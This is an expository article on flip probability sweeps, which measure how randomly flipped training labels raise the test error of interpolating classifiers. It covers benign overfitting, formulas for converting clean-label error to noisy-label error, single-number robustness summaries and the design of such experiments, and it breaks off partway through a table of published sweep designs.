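# Excess classification error under training label noise: how flip probability sweeps measure the robustness of interpolating classifiers

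## Interpolating classifiers, label noise and the best achievable error

In machine learning, a classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of K classes, and label noise is the presence of wrong class labels in the examples used to train it. A flip probability sweep measures how much harm these wrong labels do. An experimenter takes correctly labelled examples, makes a chosen share of the labels wrong, trains a classifier on the result and counts its mistakes on new examples, then repeats this with a larger share. The sweep is most interesting for classifiers that fit every training label, including the wrong ones. Large neural networks often do this, and statisticians long expected any classifier that did so to predict badly.

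### A two-class example

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates classification with a shopper who wants to tell good mangoes from bad ones by colour and softness. Each mango is represented by two numbers between 0 and 1, so the input dimension is D = 2, and there are K = 2 classes. Suppose the shopper has tasted n = 1,000 mangoes and recorded a verdict on each in a notebook, which is the training set. A learning algorithm turns the training set into a classifier, in effect a map of the colour-softness square with some regions marked "good" and the rest "bad". The test set consists of mangoes from the same market that were not used in training, and the test error is the share of them that the classifier gets wrong.

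Suppose also that half of all mangoes are good and that colour and softness fully determine which ones. A classifier could then label every mango correctly, so the Bayes error, the lowest error any classifier could reach on a given distribution of inputs and labels, is zero. If instead one mango in twenty tasted the opposite of others with the same colour and softness, no classifier using only those two measurements could have an error below 5%.

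Now a careless friend copies the notebook and, for each mango independently, writes down the opposite verdict with probability p = 0.1. This p is the flip probability, and about 100 of the 1,000 copied labels are wrong. The best map has not changed. At every point of the square, nine labels in ten are still right, so a majority vote among enough similar mangoes would still give the correct answer. With two classes, this holds for any p below one half. Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, state that for K classes, replacing a fraction of the labels with random ones leaves the best classifier unchanged. The open question is whether a given algorithm still learns that classifier from the noisy labels.

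The friend is equally likely to mislabel any mango. *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026) calls this symmetric noise. It also lists asymmetric noise, where the chance of an error depends on the true class, and instance-dependent noise, where it varies from one example to the next. All three are random processes, which Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes from poisoning attacks, where an adversary corrupts the data.

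A classifier interpolates if it reproduces every label in its training set. If it is trained on the copied notebook, it must reproduce all 1,000 mango labels, including the 100 or so wrong ones. The simplest such classifier is one-nearest-neighbour, which gives a new mango the label of the most similar mango in the notebook. Each training mango is its own nearest neighbour, so it gets the label recorded for it in the notebook.

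### Why fitting wrong labels looked fatal

Belkin (2021), in *Fit without fear*, quotes two statistics books to show the received opinion of interpolation. According to one, a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly". In the other, a procedure is rejected because it may produce a function that passes through all the data and so is "not a reasonable estimate". Curve fitting shows where this opinion comes from. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through any n noisy points, but it swings far from the underlying curve between them. Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022), in *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, use this example to illustrate an interpolating method whose predictions become arbitrarily bad.

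There was also a mathematical reason. Classical learning theory controls the distance between test error and training error through the capacity of the class of classifiers an algorithm can choose from, meaning how flexibly that class can fit arbitrary labels. A typical result states that, with high probability and for every classifier in the class,

test error − training error < C · √(capacity / n),

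where C stands for constants and slowly growing terms. When capacity is small compared with n, a low training error guarantees a low test error. A class rich enough to fit any labelling of n examples has a capacity of at least about n. The right-hand side is then around 1 or larger, and the inequality guarantees nothing, since no error rate exceeds 1 anyway. Strictly, a missing guarantee does not prove failure, as Sterkenburg and colleagues point out. Most statisticians nonetheless took a perfect fit as a warning sign.

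Label noise makes the difficulty worse. If the same friend copies the test labels with the same rate of slips, even the perfect map of the mangoes disagrees with a tenth of them, so no map can have an expected test error below 0.1. An interpolating map has zero training error, so the gap between its training error and its expected test error is at least 0.1 however many mangoes the shopper tastes. No bound on this gap that shrinks to zero as n grows can be true of such a map. At p = 0.4, a bound on the test error would have to be at least 0.4 to be correct and below 0.5, the error of a coin toss, to be useful. Belkin knew of no general bound that tight and doubted that one could exist, because the capacity term would have to reflect the amount of noise in the data.

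According to *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (Belkin, Hsu and Mitra, 2018), the great majority of theoretical analyses allowed interpolation only where there was little or no label noise. The well-known exception was one-nearest-neighbour. Cover and Hart showed in 1967 that its error, in the limit of large n, is at most twice the Bayes error. This is a real guarantee for a rule that memorises its data, but a factor of two is large, and Belkin thinks it plausible that the field dismissed the rule as an aberration for that reason.

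### The random-label experiment and "benign overfitting"

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They then trained standard image networks on the relabelled data without changing any training settings. Training did not stall, even though nothing in the images predicted the labels any longer. The table gives error rates in percent for networks trained without weight decay, data augmentation or other explicit measures against overfitting.

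| Network | Training error, true labels | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 0.0 | 14.25 | 0.0 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 0.0 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 0.0 | 47.61 | 0.0 | 89.52 |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 0.0 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

With ten classes, guessing gives an error of 90%, so the networks trained on random labels had memorised them and learned nothing that carried over to new images. On ImageNet, with about 1.3 million images and 1,000 classes, a larger network reproduced 95% of the random labels, and still 91% with weight decay and dropout (two common restraints on memorisation) switched on. A small, simple subset of the functions a network can express could not have fitted random labels, so the theoretical problem cannot be solved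 by assuming that training only ever reaches such a subset, to which the classical bounds would apply.

No classifier can beat chance on the test set when the training labels are pure noise, so the partly corrupted runs are more informative about robustness. In these runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced each label, with a set probability, by a class drawn uniformly from all ten. The drawn class is correct one time in ten, so full corruption corresponds to a flip probability of p = 0.9. The networks fitted every corrupted training set perfectly, and their test error rose steadily towards 90% as corruption increased. At intermediate levels, the networks learned the remaining signal while memorising the noise. This was an early flip probability sweep, though Zhang and colleagues did not use that name.

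If a dataset's original labels are almost free of errors, some refined versions of the classical bounds might still account for good predictions on it. Belkin and colleagues ruled out this explanation in their kernel study by deliberately adding label noise, which guarantees a Bayes error above zero. They used kernel machines, which make predictions by adding up weighted similarities between a new input and every training example. On a synthetic two-class problem and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, interpolating kernel machines stayed close to the Bayes error on similarly corrupted test labels. They did much better than chance even when random labels had replaced 80% of the originals. Interpolating classifiers can therefore predict well despite noisy labels without relying on anything specific to deep networks.

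Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, cited Zhang and colleagues' runs with partly corrupted labels as their motivating example and looked for the simplest setting in which theory could explain them. They chose linear regression with more parameters than examples and studied the smallest-norm solution that fits the data exactly. They proved that fitting the noise adds almost no prediction error when the data vary slightly in many more directions than there are examples, and those directions hardly matter for prediction. The solution spreads the label noise over those directions, where it has little effect on predictions. The phenomenon is usually called benign overfitting, after the paper's title.

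That name overstates the result in the original plot, since test error rose with corruption in the sweep. Mallinar and colleagues argued in 2022 that interpolating networks on real data mostly have test error above the Bayes error but below chance level. They called this case "tempered", as opposed to "benign" or "catastrophic".

### Why training error cannot rank these classifiers

On true labels, all four networks in the table have zero training error, but their test errors range from 14% to 49%. According to the chapter *Generalization in Deep Learning* in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, all candidate models normally fit the training data in practice, so they can improve only on new data.

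The mangoes show how wide the range can be. Here are three maps, all in perfect agreement with the miscopied notebook:

- The nearest-neighbour map has a small wrong patch around each miscopied mango. A new mango's nearest neighbour is a miscopied one about one time in ten, so the map errs on about 10% of new mangoes, plus a few near the border between good and bad.
- A lookup map returns the notebook's verdict for the 1,000 mangoes in it and "good" for everything else. It errs on half of all new mangoes.
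- A dotted map follows the correct rule everywhere except at the exact points where the miscopied mangoes sit. A new mango practically never has exactly the same colour and softness as an old one, so the error is zero.

No algorithm could draw the dotted map without already knowing the correct rule, but the map exists and fits the notebook exactly as well as the lookup map does. Checking the maps against the original, correct notebook would not distinguish them either, because interpolation forces all three to be wrong on the same 100 or so training mangoes. The experimenter can tell them apart only by testing them on new mangoes.

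### What robustness to label noise means

The clean error e is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets wrong, measured against unflipped test labels. A sweep measures a training method's robustness to label noise by how little e rises when the experimenter corrupts the training labels. The dotted map is perfectly robust by this standard, while the nearest-neighbour map loses about one percentage point of accuracy for each percentage point of wrong training labels.

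In machine learning, robustness often refers instead to performance on altered test inputs, such as blurred photographs, images that an attacker has subtly modified, or mangoes from a different market. The training labels may be flawless in all of these cases. A classifier can be completely robust to label noise but not to altered inputs. The dotted map has zero clean error, yet anyone able to nudge a mango's colour and softness onto one of the dots would fool it. Belkin and colleagues proposed that interpolating noisy labels may help explain why tiny changes to an image can fool a network.

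Methods that try to undo label noise are also usually called "robust". In *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*, Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) explain that the direct approach, deleting or correcting suspicious labels, is weak because a mislabelled example is hard to tell from a correct but difficult one. They instead added a layer to the network that estimates how often each class turns into each other class. On photographs of house numbers, an ordinary network tolerated up to 30% flipped labels and the modified one up to 70%. Such a method works by keeping the network's predictions from following the wrong labels, so the final classifier need not interpolate. A sweep can still be run on it, but the resulting curve measures how well the correction works rather than how robust interpolating classifiers are. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*,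 leave the training objective unchanged and treat the sensitivity of interpolating classifiers to wrong labels as a regularity to explain, not necessarily a defect to repair.

### What a sweep plots

A sweep plots test error, normally the clean error, against p. Each point represents one trained classifier or, better, the average of several. For example, *Planning to Learn* (2026), which compares ways of training networks, flips growing fractions of the training labels, keeps the test labels clean, and repeats the MNIST runs with 30 random seeds.

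A plot of test error against the flip probability p shows how much harm a given share of wrong labels does. The curve starts at the ordinary test error, where p = 0, and its rise from there is the increase in error due to the noise. The excess classification error is the curve's height above the Bayes error, provided that both are scored on the same kind of labels.

Testing whether more data would remove the harm takes several curves, one for each training set size n. Mallinar and colleagues plotted these curves for a large image network that sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into animals and vehicles. As n grew, the curves settled on a limiting curve, the noise profile, on which error still rose with the share of wrong labels. The nearest-neighbour map of the mangoes behaves the same way. A notebook with a million entries has much smaller wrong patches than one with a thousand, but it has a thousand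 times as many, so together they still cover about a tenth of the mangoes on sale.

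## Computing excess error when labels are flipped

Two sweeps of the same classifier can produce curves of quite different shapes because experimenters corrupt labels in different ways. Some also score the classifier on clean test labels, while others flip the test labels too. Simple algebra converts one version into the other.

### Two conventions for flipping

With two classes, a wrong label can only be the other one. With more classes, an experimenter who flips labels symmetrically also has to choose among the wrong ones. One convention picks uniformly from the other K − 1 classes, so each particular wrong label has probability p/(K − 1). Chen, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding and Utilizing Deep Neural Networks Trained with Noisy Labels*, define symmetric noise this way. The other convention, which Zhang and colleagues followed, selects each label with some probability r and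 replaces it with a class drawn from all K. Since one draw in K returns the original label, the share of labels that end up wrong is only

p = r · (K − 1)/K.

Both conventions are common, and *DivideMix* (Li, Socher and Hoi, 2020), which introduces a method for training on noisy labels, reports results under each. "40% noise" can mean that 40% of labels are wrong, but if it refers to r, the share of wrong labels is 20% with two classes, 36% with ten and 39.6% with 100. A curve plotted against r therefore needs its horizontal axis rescaled before it can be compared with one plotted against p.

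Labels carry no information when the correct label is exactly as likely as each wrong one. Under the first convention this happens when 1 − p = p/(K − 1), which gives p = (K − 1)/K, or 0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Under the second convention it happens at r = 1 for any number of classes. Above this level in the first convention, the labels become informative again. With two classes, labels flipped 80% of the time are as useful as labels flipped 20% of the time, provided the person using them knows to reverse them.

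Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, tested where accuracy drops. They trained logistic regression on a two-class synthetic problem and a small convolutional network on MNIST, which has ten classes. Accuracy stayed near the best achievable until p approached 0.5 on the synthetic problem and 0.9 on MNIST, then fell sharply. They also proved that noise is certain to leave the best classifier unchanged for every data distribution only if it spreads wrong labels evenly over the other classes and the correct label stays the most likely one. The amount of noise may vary from input to input.

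### From clean error to noisy-label error

Suppose a map of the mangoes has clean error e, and the careless friend copies the test verdicts too, slipping with probability p each time. The map disagrees with a copied verdict in two cases. Either the map is right and the friend slipped, which has probability (1 − e)p, or the map is wrong and the friend copied correctly, which has probability e(1 − p). If both are wrong they agree, since there is only one wrong answer. Adding the two cases gives

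noisy-label error = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = p + (1 − 2p)e.

The derivation assumes that the friend's slips have nothing to do with where the map errs.

If colour and softness fully determine the true verdict, the best map has e = 0, and the Bayes error on noisy labels is p for any p below 1/2. A map's excess error is therefore (1 − 2p)e on noisy labels and e on clean labels. At p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the noisy-label error is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.32, and the excess is 0.12 on noisy labels and 0.20 on clean ones. Subtracting the noisy-label Bayes error from the clean-label error would wrongly give an excess of 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, making a map that is wrong about one mango in five appear perfect.

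When the clean labels are partly random, even the best classifier has a clean error b, the Bayes error. The formula that converts clean error to noisy error applies to this classifier too, so a classifier with clean error e has an excess error of e − b on clean labels and (1 − 2p)(e − b) on noisy ones, where p is the flip probability. For example, if one mango in twenty tastes different from others that look the same, b = 0.05. With p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the excess error is 0.15 on clean labels and 0.09 on noisy ones.

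With K classes, a wrong prediction can still match a flipped label by luck, with probability p/(K − 1). The formula becomes

noisy-label error = p + (1 − pK/(K − 1)) · e.

Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, prove a general version for any loss whose values over the K possible labels sum to a constant. Counting mistakes is such a loss, because any given prediction is wrong for exactly K − 1 of the K labels. For ten classes at p = 0.2 and e = 0.2, the noisy-label error is about 0.356 and the excess is about 0.156.

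The formula is simpler in terms of r: noisy-label error = e + r(1 − 1/K − e). Noise in the test labels moves the measured error a fraction r of the way from its clean value to chance. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, state this relation for the Bayes error. They use it to test methods that estimate an unknown Bayes error, by injecting a known amount of noise into a real dataset and checking whether the estimate rises as predicted.

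At a fixed p below the no-information level, the conversion multiplies every classifier's excess by the same positive number, so classifiers rank in the same order on noisy test labels as on clean ones. The multiplier shrinks as p grows, so excesses on noisy labels are not directly comparable across a sweep. A coin toss has a clean excess of 0.5 on the mangoes, but at p = 0.45 its excess on noisy labels is 0.05. The same caution applies to the kernel machines of Belkin, Ma and Mandal, whose closeness to the Bayes error was measured on corrupted test labels. With 80% random labels drawn from all classes, the multiplier is 0.2, so a gap of two percentage points on those labels corresponds to ten on clean ones.

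Theoretical papers often treat the noise as part of the data distribution and report excess on noisy labels without saying so each time. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, compares five interpolating learners on a synthetic two-class task with 4,096 training examples. The flip probability is 0.2 for half of the inputs and 0.1 for the other half. The excess on noisy labels ranges from 0.001 for a specially constructed learner to 0.131 for a full-depth decision tree, with one-nearest-neighbour at 0.125. Nikolaou's exact two-class formula weights each departure from the best prediction by the difference between the two label probabilities at that input, which is 0.6 or 0.8 here. The clean error of one-nearest-neighbour is therefore between 0.125/0.8 and 0.125/0.6, or roughly 16% to 21%.

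An experimenter who has only noisy test labels but knows p can solve the formula for e, though the resulting estimate is less precise. With 10,000 test examples, the noisy-label error has a standard error of about half a percentage point. At p = 0.4 with two classes, solving for e means dividing by 0.2, which increases the standard error to about two and a half points.

### One classifier, two shapes

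With two classes, a nearest-neighbour classifier's error on clean test labels nearly equals the flip probability p. Many neural networks behave similarly, for reasons that need their own explanation. If an interpolating classifier's clean error e equals p exactly, its error curve on clean test labels is the straight line e = p. On test labels flipped with the same probability, its error is p + (1 − 2p)p = 2p(1 − p), which rises steeply at first and flattens as p approaches 1/2.

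| p | Clean error, also clean excess | Noisy-label error | Excess on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

The excess error on noisy test labels peaks at p = 0.25 and falls to zero at p = 0.5, even though the classifier gets steadily worse as p increases. The excess reaches zero because no classifier can do better than random guessing on labels flipped with probability 0.5.

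A straight line of slope one also indicates a classifier that reproduces all the noise in its training data if the test labels are clean, but a perfect classifier if they are noisy, because its only errors are then on the flipped test labels.

The curved version has a history of its own. Chen and colleagues corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10, trained a 110-layer network on one half of the data and tested it on the other half, which contained the same kind of noise. They proposed that such a network's predictions follow the same distribution as the noisy labels. A prediction and a test label then agree if both are correct, or if both happen to land on the same wrong class:

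test accuracy = (1 − p)² + p²/(K − 1).

This is the K-class formula with e = p, written as an accuracy. For two classes it reduces to 1 − 2p(1 − p). The measured accuracies followed the quadratic closely, though some points lay slightly below it. Chen and colleagues attribute this to small differences between the two halves of the data and to errors the network makes even without noise. They also report that the formula fits the partly corrupted runs of Zhang and colleagues, but those runs drew replacement labels from all ten classes, so the comparison needs some care.

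Some of Chen and colleagues' networks did not interpolate. They were trained on randomly shifted and mirrored copies of the images, which makes wrong labels harder to memorise, and training accuracy was only 58% at p = 0.7 and 24% at p = 0.9. The quadratic still fit well, so a good fit does not show that a network has reproduced its training labels.

Chen and colleagues also inverted the formula to estimate how noisy a dataset is. With ten classes, an accuracy of 64.4% on held-out noisy labels implies p = 0.2. This estimate attributes all errors to label noise, so it is too high if the network would misclassify some images even after training on clean labels.

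### Intercept, increase and room

A clean-label curve e(p) divides the distance from zero error to chance into three parts:

- the intercept e(0), which is the error without added noise;
- the increase e(p) − e(0), which is the harm done by the flipped labels;
- the remaining room, (K − 1)/K − e(p), which is how much further the error can rise before it reaches chance.

The intercept combines the Bayes error with the error from whatever the classifier failed to learn from clean data. The Bayes error of a real dataset is unknown, so an experimenter can usually attribute only the increase above the intercept to the flips. Some labels may be wrong even at p = 0. Chen and colleagues found a few doubtful ones in the original CIFAR-10, such as a probable horse labelled as a dog.

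Zhu and colleagues interpreted their CIFAR-10 sweeps in a similar way. They trained linear classifiers on features from networks trained without the noisy labels. They took a flat accuracy curve as a sign of robustness and accuracy at zero noise as a measure of feature quality. A linear classifier on raw pixels also gave a fairly flat curve, but at a much lower accuracy.

A poor classifier can look insensitive to label noise because its error has little room to rise. Suppose that noise turns 30% of a classifier's predictions into random guesses and leaves the rest unchanged. With two classes, the error rises by 0.3 × (0.5 − e(0)). That is 13.5 percentage points for a classifier that starts at 5% error but only 3 points for one that starts at 40%, even though the noise randomizes the same share of predictions in both.

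*Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) compares loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise, on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Cross-entropy is the usual choice. Ghosh and colleagues' theory predicts that some losses, including mean absolute error, tolerate noise. The table gives percentages at p = 0.4, and random guessing gives 99% error.

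| Loss function | Intercept | Increase | Room left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.75 | 29.50 | 46.75 |
| Mean absolute error | 83.26 | 9.45 | 6.29 |

Error rose a third as much with mean absolute error as with cross-entropy, but the network trained with mean absolute error had barely learned the task from clean labels, so its error could not rise as far. The noise caused 60% of the possible increase with mean absolute error and 39% with cross-entropy. Mean absolute error was more robust on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, where both losses start at around 90% accuracy. At p = 0.4, accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.3% with mean absolute error and from 93.5% to 69.7% with cross-entropy.

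A weak classifier can give a flat curve because its error starts close to chance and has little room to rise. It may also be too rigid to follow either the signal or the noise. In *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015) make this second point about models that are too general to fit their data. An interpolating classifier fits every training label, so it cannot be rigid in this sense, but its error can still start close to chance.

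### Single-number summaries

Researchers who compare many classifiers often want one number per curve. The slope near zero is the simplest: the increase between p = 0 and some small p, divided by that p. The area under the curve adds up the error over the whole range of p. The relative loss of accuracy, which Sáez and colleagues examine, divides the drop in accuracy by the starting accuracy. They propose the equalized loss of accuracy as a correction, which divides the error at the chosen p by the starting accuracy. In terms of clean error,

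relative loss = (e(p) − e(0)) / (1 − e(0)),

equalized loss = e(p) / (1 − e(0)).

The equalized loss equals the relative loss plus e(0)/(1 − e(0)), a penalty for error without label noise. Lower values are better for all four summaries. The table applies them to four idealised two-class classifiers. The three-neighbour vote gives a new mango the majority label of its three nearest neighbours. Away from the border between good and bad, it errs only when at least two of those labels are wrong, so its error is 3p² − 2p³. It does not interpolate, but its curve is a useful test of the summaries.

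| Classifier | Slope at p = 0 | Area, p from 0 to 0.5 | Relative loss at p = 0.2 | Equalized loss at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error equal to p | 1 | 0.125 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Three-neighbour vote | 0 | 0.094 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Constant 20% error | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Coin toss | 0 | 0.250 | 0 | 1.00 |

The slope does not distinguish the last three classifiers, although the three-neighbour vote's error reaches chance by p = 0.5. The slope is also hard to measure, because dividing a small difference between two noisy estimates by a small p magnifies their errors. On noisy test labels, the slope is misleading. A classifier with constant clean error e has a slope of 1 − 2e there, only because the test labels get worse as p increases.

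The area under the error curve is almost the same for the three-neighbour vote as for a classifier that is wrong 20% of the time at every noise level, because it combines the error at p = 0 with the increase caused by flipping labels. It also depends on the range of p tested. Subtracting the error at p = 0 first isolates the increase, but again favours classifiers whose error has little room to rise.

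The relative loss rates the coin toss as perfectly robust. Miranda, Oliveira and colleagues (2017), in *How Noisy Data Affects Geometric Semantic Genetic Programming*, give a less extreme example, in which a method that stays at 50% accuracy scores better than one that falls from 80% to 75%. The same problem occurs on real data. Sáez and colleagues trained a decision-tree method and a support vector machine on 32 datasets, with and without changing 10% of the training labels. On a vowel-recognition dataset, the tree's accuracy fell from 78.6% to 74.9% and the support vector machine's from 99.3% to 87.1%. The relative loss is lower for the tree (0.047 against 0.123), although the support vector machine was still 12 points more accurate after the noise. The equalized loss is lower for the support vector machine (0.130 against 0.319).

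The tree has the lower relative loss on 23 of the 32 datasets, but each classifier has the lower equalized loss on 16, the same split as for accuracy under noise. This is expected because the numerator of the equalized loss is the error under noise. The equalized loss is a reasonable guide to which classifier to use at a given noise level, but a weak measure of robustness. A classifier whose error stays at 20% as noise is added scores 0.25, the same as one whose error rises from zero to 25%.

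Sáez and colleagues also discuss an older measure, which divides the excess over the Bayes error by the Bayes error. They set it aside because the Bayes error of a real dataset is rarely known. The ratio is also undefined on a synthetic task with deterministic labels, because the clean Bayes error is zero.

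## Running a flip probability sweep

For an interpolating classifier, the steps of a flip probability sweep are:

1. Fix a training set and a test set with labels that are as clean as possible. Remove any test example that also appears in the training set, because an interpolating classifier will repeat the training label for it, right or wrong.
2. Choose the values of p. Include p = 0, which gives the intercept, and spread the others up to the level at which labels carry no information (0.5 for two classes, 0.9 for ten).
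3. Flip training labels at each p, once, before training starts. Leave the test labels alone.
4. Train at every p until the training error is zero.
5. Check that the classifier really reproduces its training labels, counting the flipped examples separately.
6. Score the fully trained classifier on the clean test labels.
7. Repeat with different random seeds, then repeat the whole sweep at several training set sizes n.

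The flips in step 3 have to stay fixed during training. *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) instead analyses a procedure that flips each label afresh with probability p at every training step. For p below one half, each example then has its correct label most of the time, so there is no fixed wrong label to memorise.

### Nested corruption

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, used nested corruption when they fine-tuned a language model to choose among listed answers. In nested corruption, the labels that are wrong at one p are also wrong at every higher p, which would not generally happen if the experimenter drew a new set of flips for each p. In the mango example, the careless friend would write a random number between 0 and 1 next to each mango and, at each p, flip its verdict if the number is below p. A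 mango with the number 0.03 has a wrong verdict at both p = 0.05 and p = 0.1, while one with the number 0.07 has a wrong verdict only at p = 0.1. With more than two classes, the experimenter should also pick each example's wrong label in advance, so that it stays the same from level to level.

Nesting makes the difference between two points on the curve less noisy. Part of the gain is in the number of flips. The realised share of wrong labels varies around p by chance, and the variance of the difference between the shares at p₁ and p₂ is

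separate draws: [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n,

nested draws: (p₂ − p₁)(1 − p₂ + p₁) / n.

With Khan and Misri's 2,818 training examples and flip probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, the difference between the fractions of labels flipped at the two levels has a standard deviation of 0.94 percentage points if the flips are drawn separately. It is 0.57 points if the draws are nested, so that every label flipped at 0.1 is also flipped at 0.2.

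Nesting also controls which examples are mislabelled, which matters because some wrong labels do more harm than others. Every example mislabelled at p = 0.1 stays mislabelled at p = 0.2, so the only change is the extra flips. If the flips were drawn separately at each p, only a fifth of those examples would also be mislabelled at p = 0.2, and the two classifiers would be trained on largely different wrong labels.

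The drawback is that an unusual set of random numbers affects the whole curve. Khan and Misri flipped 263, 548 and 1,103 labels at p = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, all slightly below the expected 282, 564 and 1,127, which is typical when the same random numbers decide all three counts. Step 7 should therefore include new random numbers as well as new training seeds. Flipping the pn examples with the lowest random numbers would remove the variation in the count.

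### Checking that the classifier interpolates

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained fully connected networks on MNIST for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. They counted a network as interpolating once its training accuracy reached 99.9%. No network with flipped labels reached that threshold, so their main experiment could not test a hypothesis about interpolating networks. Later runs with a different optimiser did interpolate. The table gives averages over ten seeds, with the standard deviation between seeds in brackets.

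| p | Epochs to memorise 90% of wrong labels | Final training accuracy (%) | Lowest test error at any epoch (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 (0.1) |
| 0.2 | 44.2 | 99.2 | 2.7 | 14.5 (0.5) |
| 0.4 | 44.5 | 98.7 | 3.5 | 34.1 (1.1) |
| 0.6 | 49.8 | 97.9 | 5.2 | 57.0 (0.9) |
| 0.8 | 71.8 | 96.3 | 13.7 | 80.0 (0.6) |

The networks had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels by the end, so their final errors are probably close to those of interpolating networks. Training accuracy alone would be a poor check at low p, because at p = 0.02 a network that has learned every correct label and memorised none of the wrong ones would still score 98%. The share of flipped examples on which the network predicts the flipped label is a much better check, and it is easy to compute because the experimenter knows which labels were flipped.

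In 2022, Mallinar and colleagues used a stricter check for fully connected networks on a two-class version of MNIST. Every network reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss of 0.0001. Because the loss keeps falling after a network classifies every training example correctly, stopping every run at the same loss makes the runs comparable in how closely they fit their labels.

### Settings that distort the curve

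Weight decay, which pulls a network's weights towards zero, can prevent interpolation. So can training on randomly altered copies of each image (data augmentation), as in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 runs. The network then has to fit the wrong label on every altered copy of a mislabelled image, which gets harder as p rises. The classifier may interpolate at low p but ignore part of the noise at high p, which makes the method look more robust than it is.

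Turning these settings off also makes networks trained on clean labels less accurate. The 2022 sweeps by Mallinar and colleagues used no weight decay or dropout, and their networks were less accurate than the best of the time. The intercept of such a curve is therefore higher than for a network trained for practical use. The only augmentation in these sweeps was random horizontal mirroring, in the two-class CIFAR-10 runs.

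Training time matters because wrong labels take longer to memorise when there are more of them. In the MNIST runs, memorising 90% of the wrong labels took 44 epochs at p = 0.2 and 72 at p = 0.8. Training for 50 epochs would have been enough at p = 0.2 but not at p = 0.8, and would have flattened the right end of the curve.

Training each network to the same loss avoids this problem, but the high-p networks then train for longer, which might itself raise the error. The experimenter can check this by training a network at p = 0 for as long as the slowest run. In Baygorrea and Gomes' experiment, the error at p = 0 was 1.5% after 200 epochs and 1.4% at its lowest, so training for longer did little harm without flipped labels.

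The choice of checkpoint, a saved copy of the network from some point in training, can change the curve more than any other choice. Networks often learn the general pattern before they memorise exceptions. In the MNIST runs, test error was lowest between epochs 3 and 6, and at epoch 5 the networks had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. An experimenter who kept the checkpoint with the lowest clean test error would report 5.2% at p = 0.6 instead of 57.0%. The lower figure fairly describes early stopping, which ends training before the network fits the noise, but it does not measure the error of an interpolating classifier. It is also slightly too low if the experimenter uses the same test images to select and score the checkpoint.

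Selecting checkpoints on validation data with flipped labels does not solve this. Independent flips leave the ranking of checkpoints unchanged on average, so this method tends to select the same early epoch as clean labels would, though it may miss that epoch if the validation set is small. Mallinar and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation to choose the stopping epoch for an early-stopped curve on photographs of house numbers, with each half of the training data serving in turn as validation data for the other. They plotted this curve separately from the one for interpolating networks.

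How much the choice of checkpoint matters depends on the network. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which were automobiles with fixed random labels. Small and shallow networks got worse at cats and dogs as they memorised the automobiles, but large, deep ones barely got worse. Replacing the automobiles with randomly labelled cats and dogs gave a similar result. However, when Wen, Teng and Zhang (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Classification*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 with p between 0.1 and 0.6, accuracy fell sharply late in training. A large network therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice of checkpoint is harmless.

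Calibration data can also contain wrong labels. Khan and Misri's training program reserves a tenth of the training examples to adjust the model's stated confidence, and in the noisy runs these examples had the same share of wrong labels as the rest. This doesn't affect the error curve, because rescaling confidence does not change the model's top answer, but it makes the confidence figures harder to interpret. The model went from overconfident on clean labels to underconfident on noisy ones, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of training from the effect of the adjustment.

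### Four published designs

Mallinar, Zane and colleagues (2024), in *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift*, used all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They turned off weight decay and augmentation because interpolating that many images at p = 0.9 takes a lot of computing even without them. The table compares their design with three others.

| Sweep | Network and data | Range of p | End of training | Runs per point |
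|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mallinar and colleagues, 2022 | Fully connected, synthetic two-class task | 0 to 0.5 | Training loss of 0.0001 | 5 |
| Mallinar and colleagues, 2022 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0 to 0.9 | 60 epochs | 3 |
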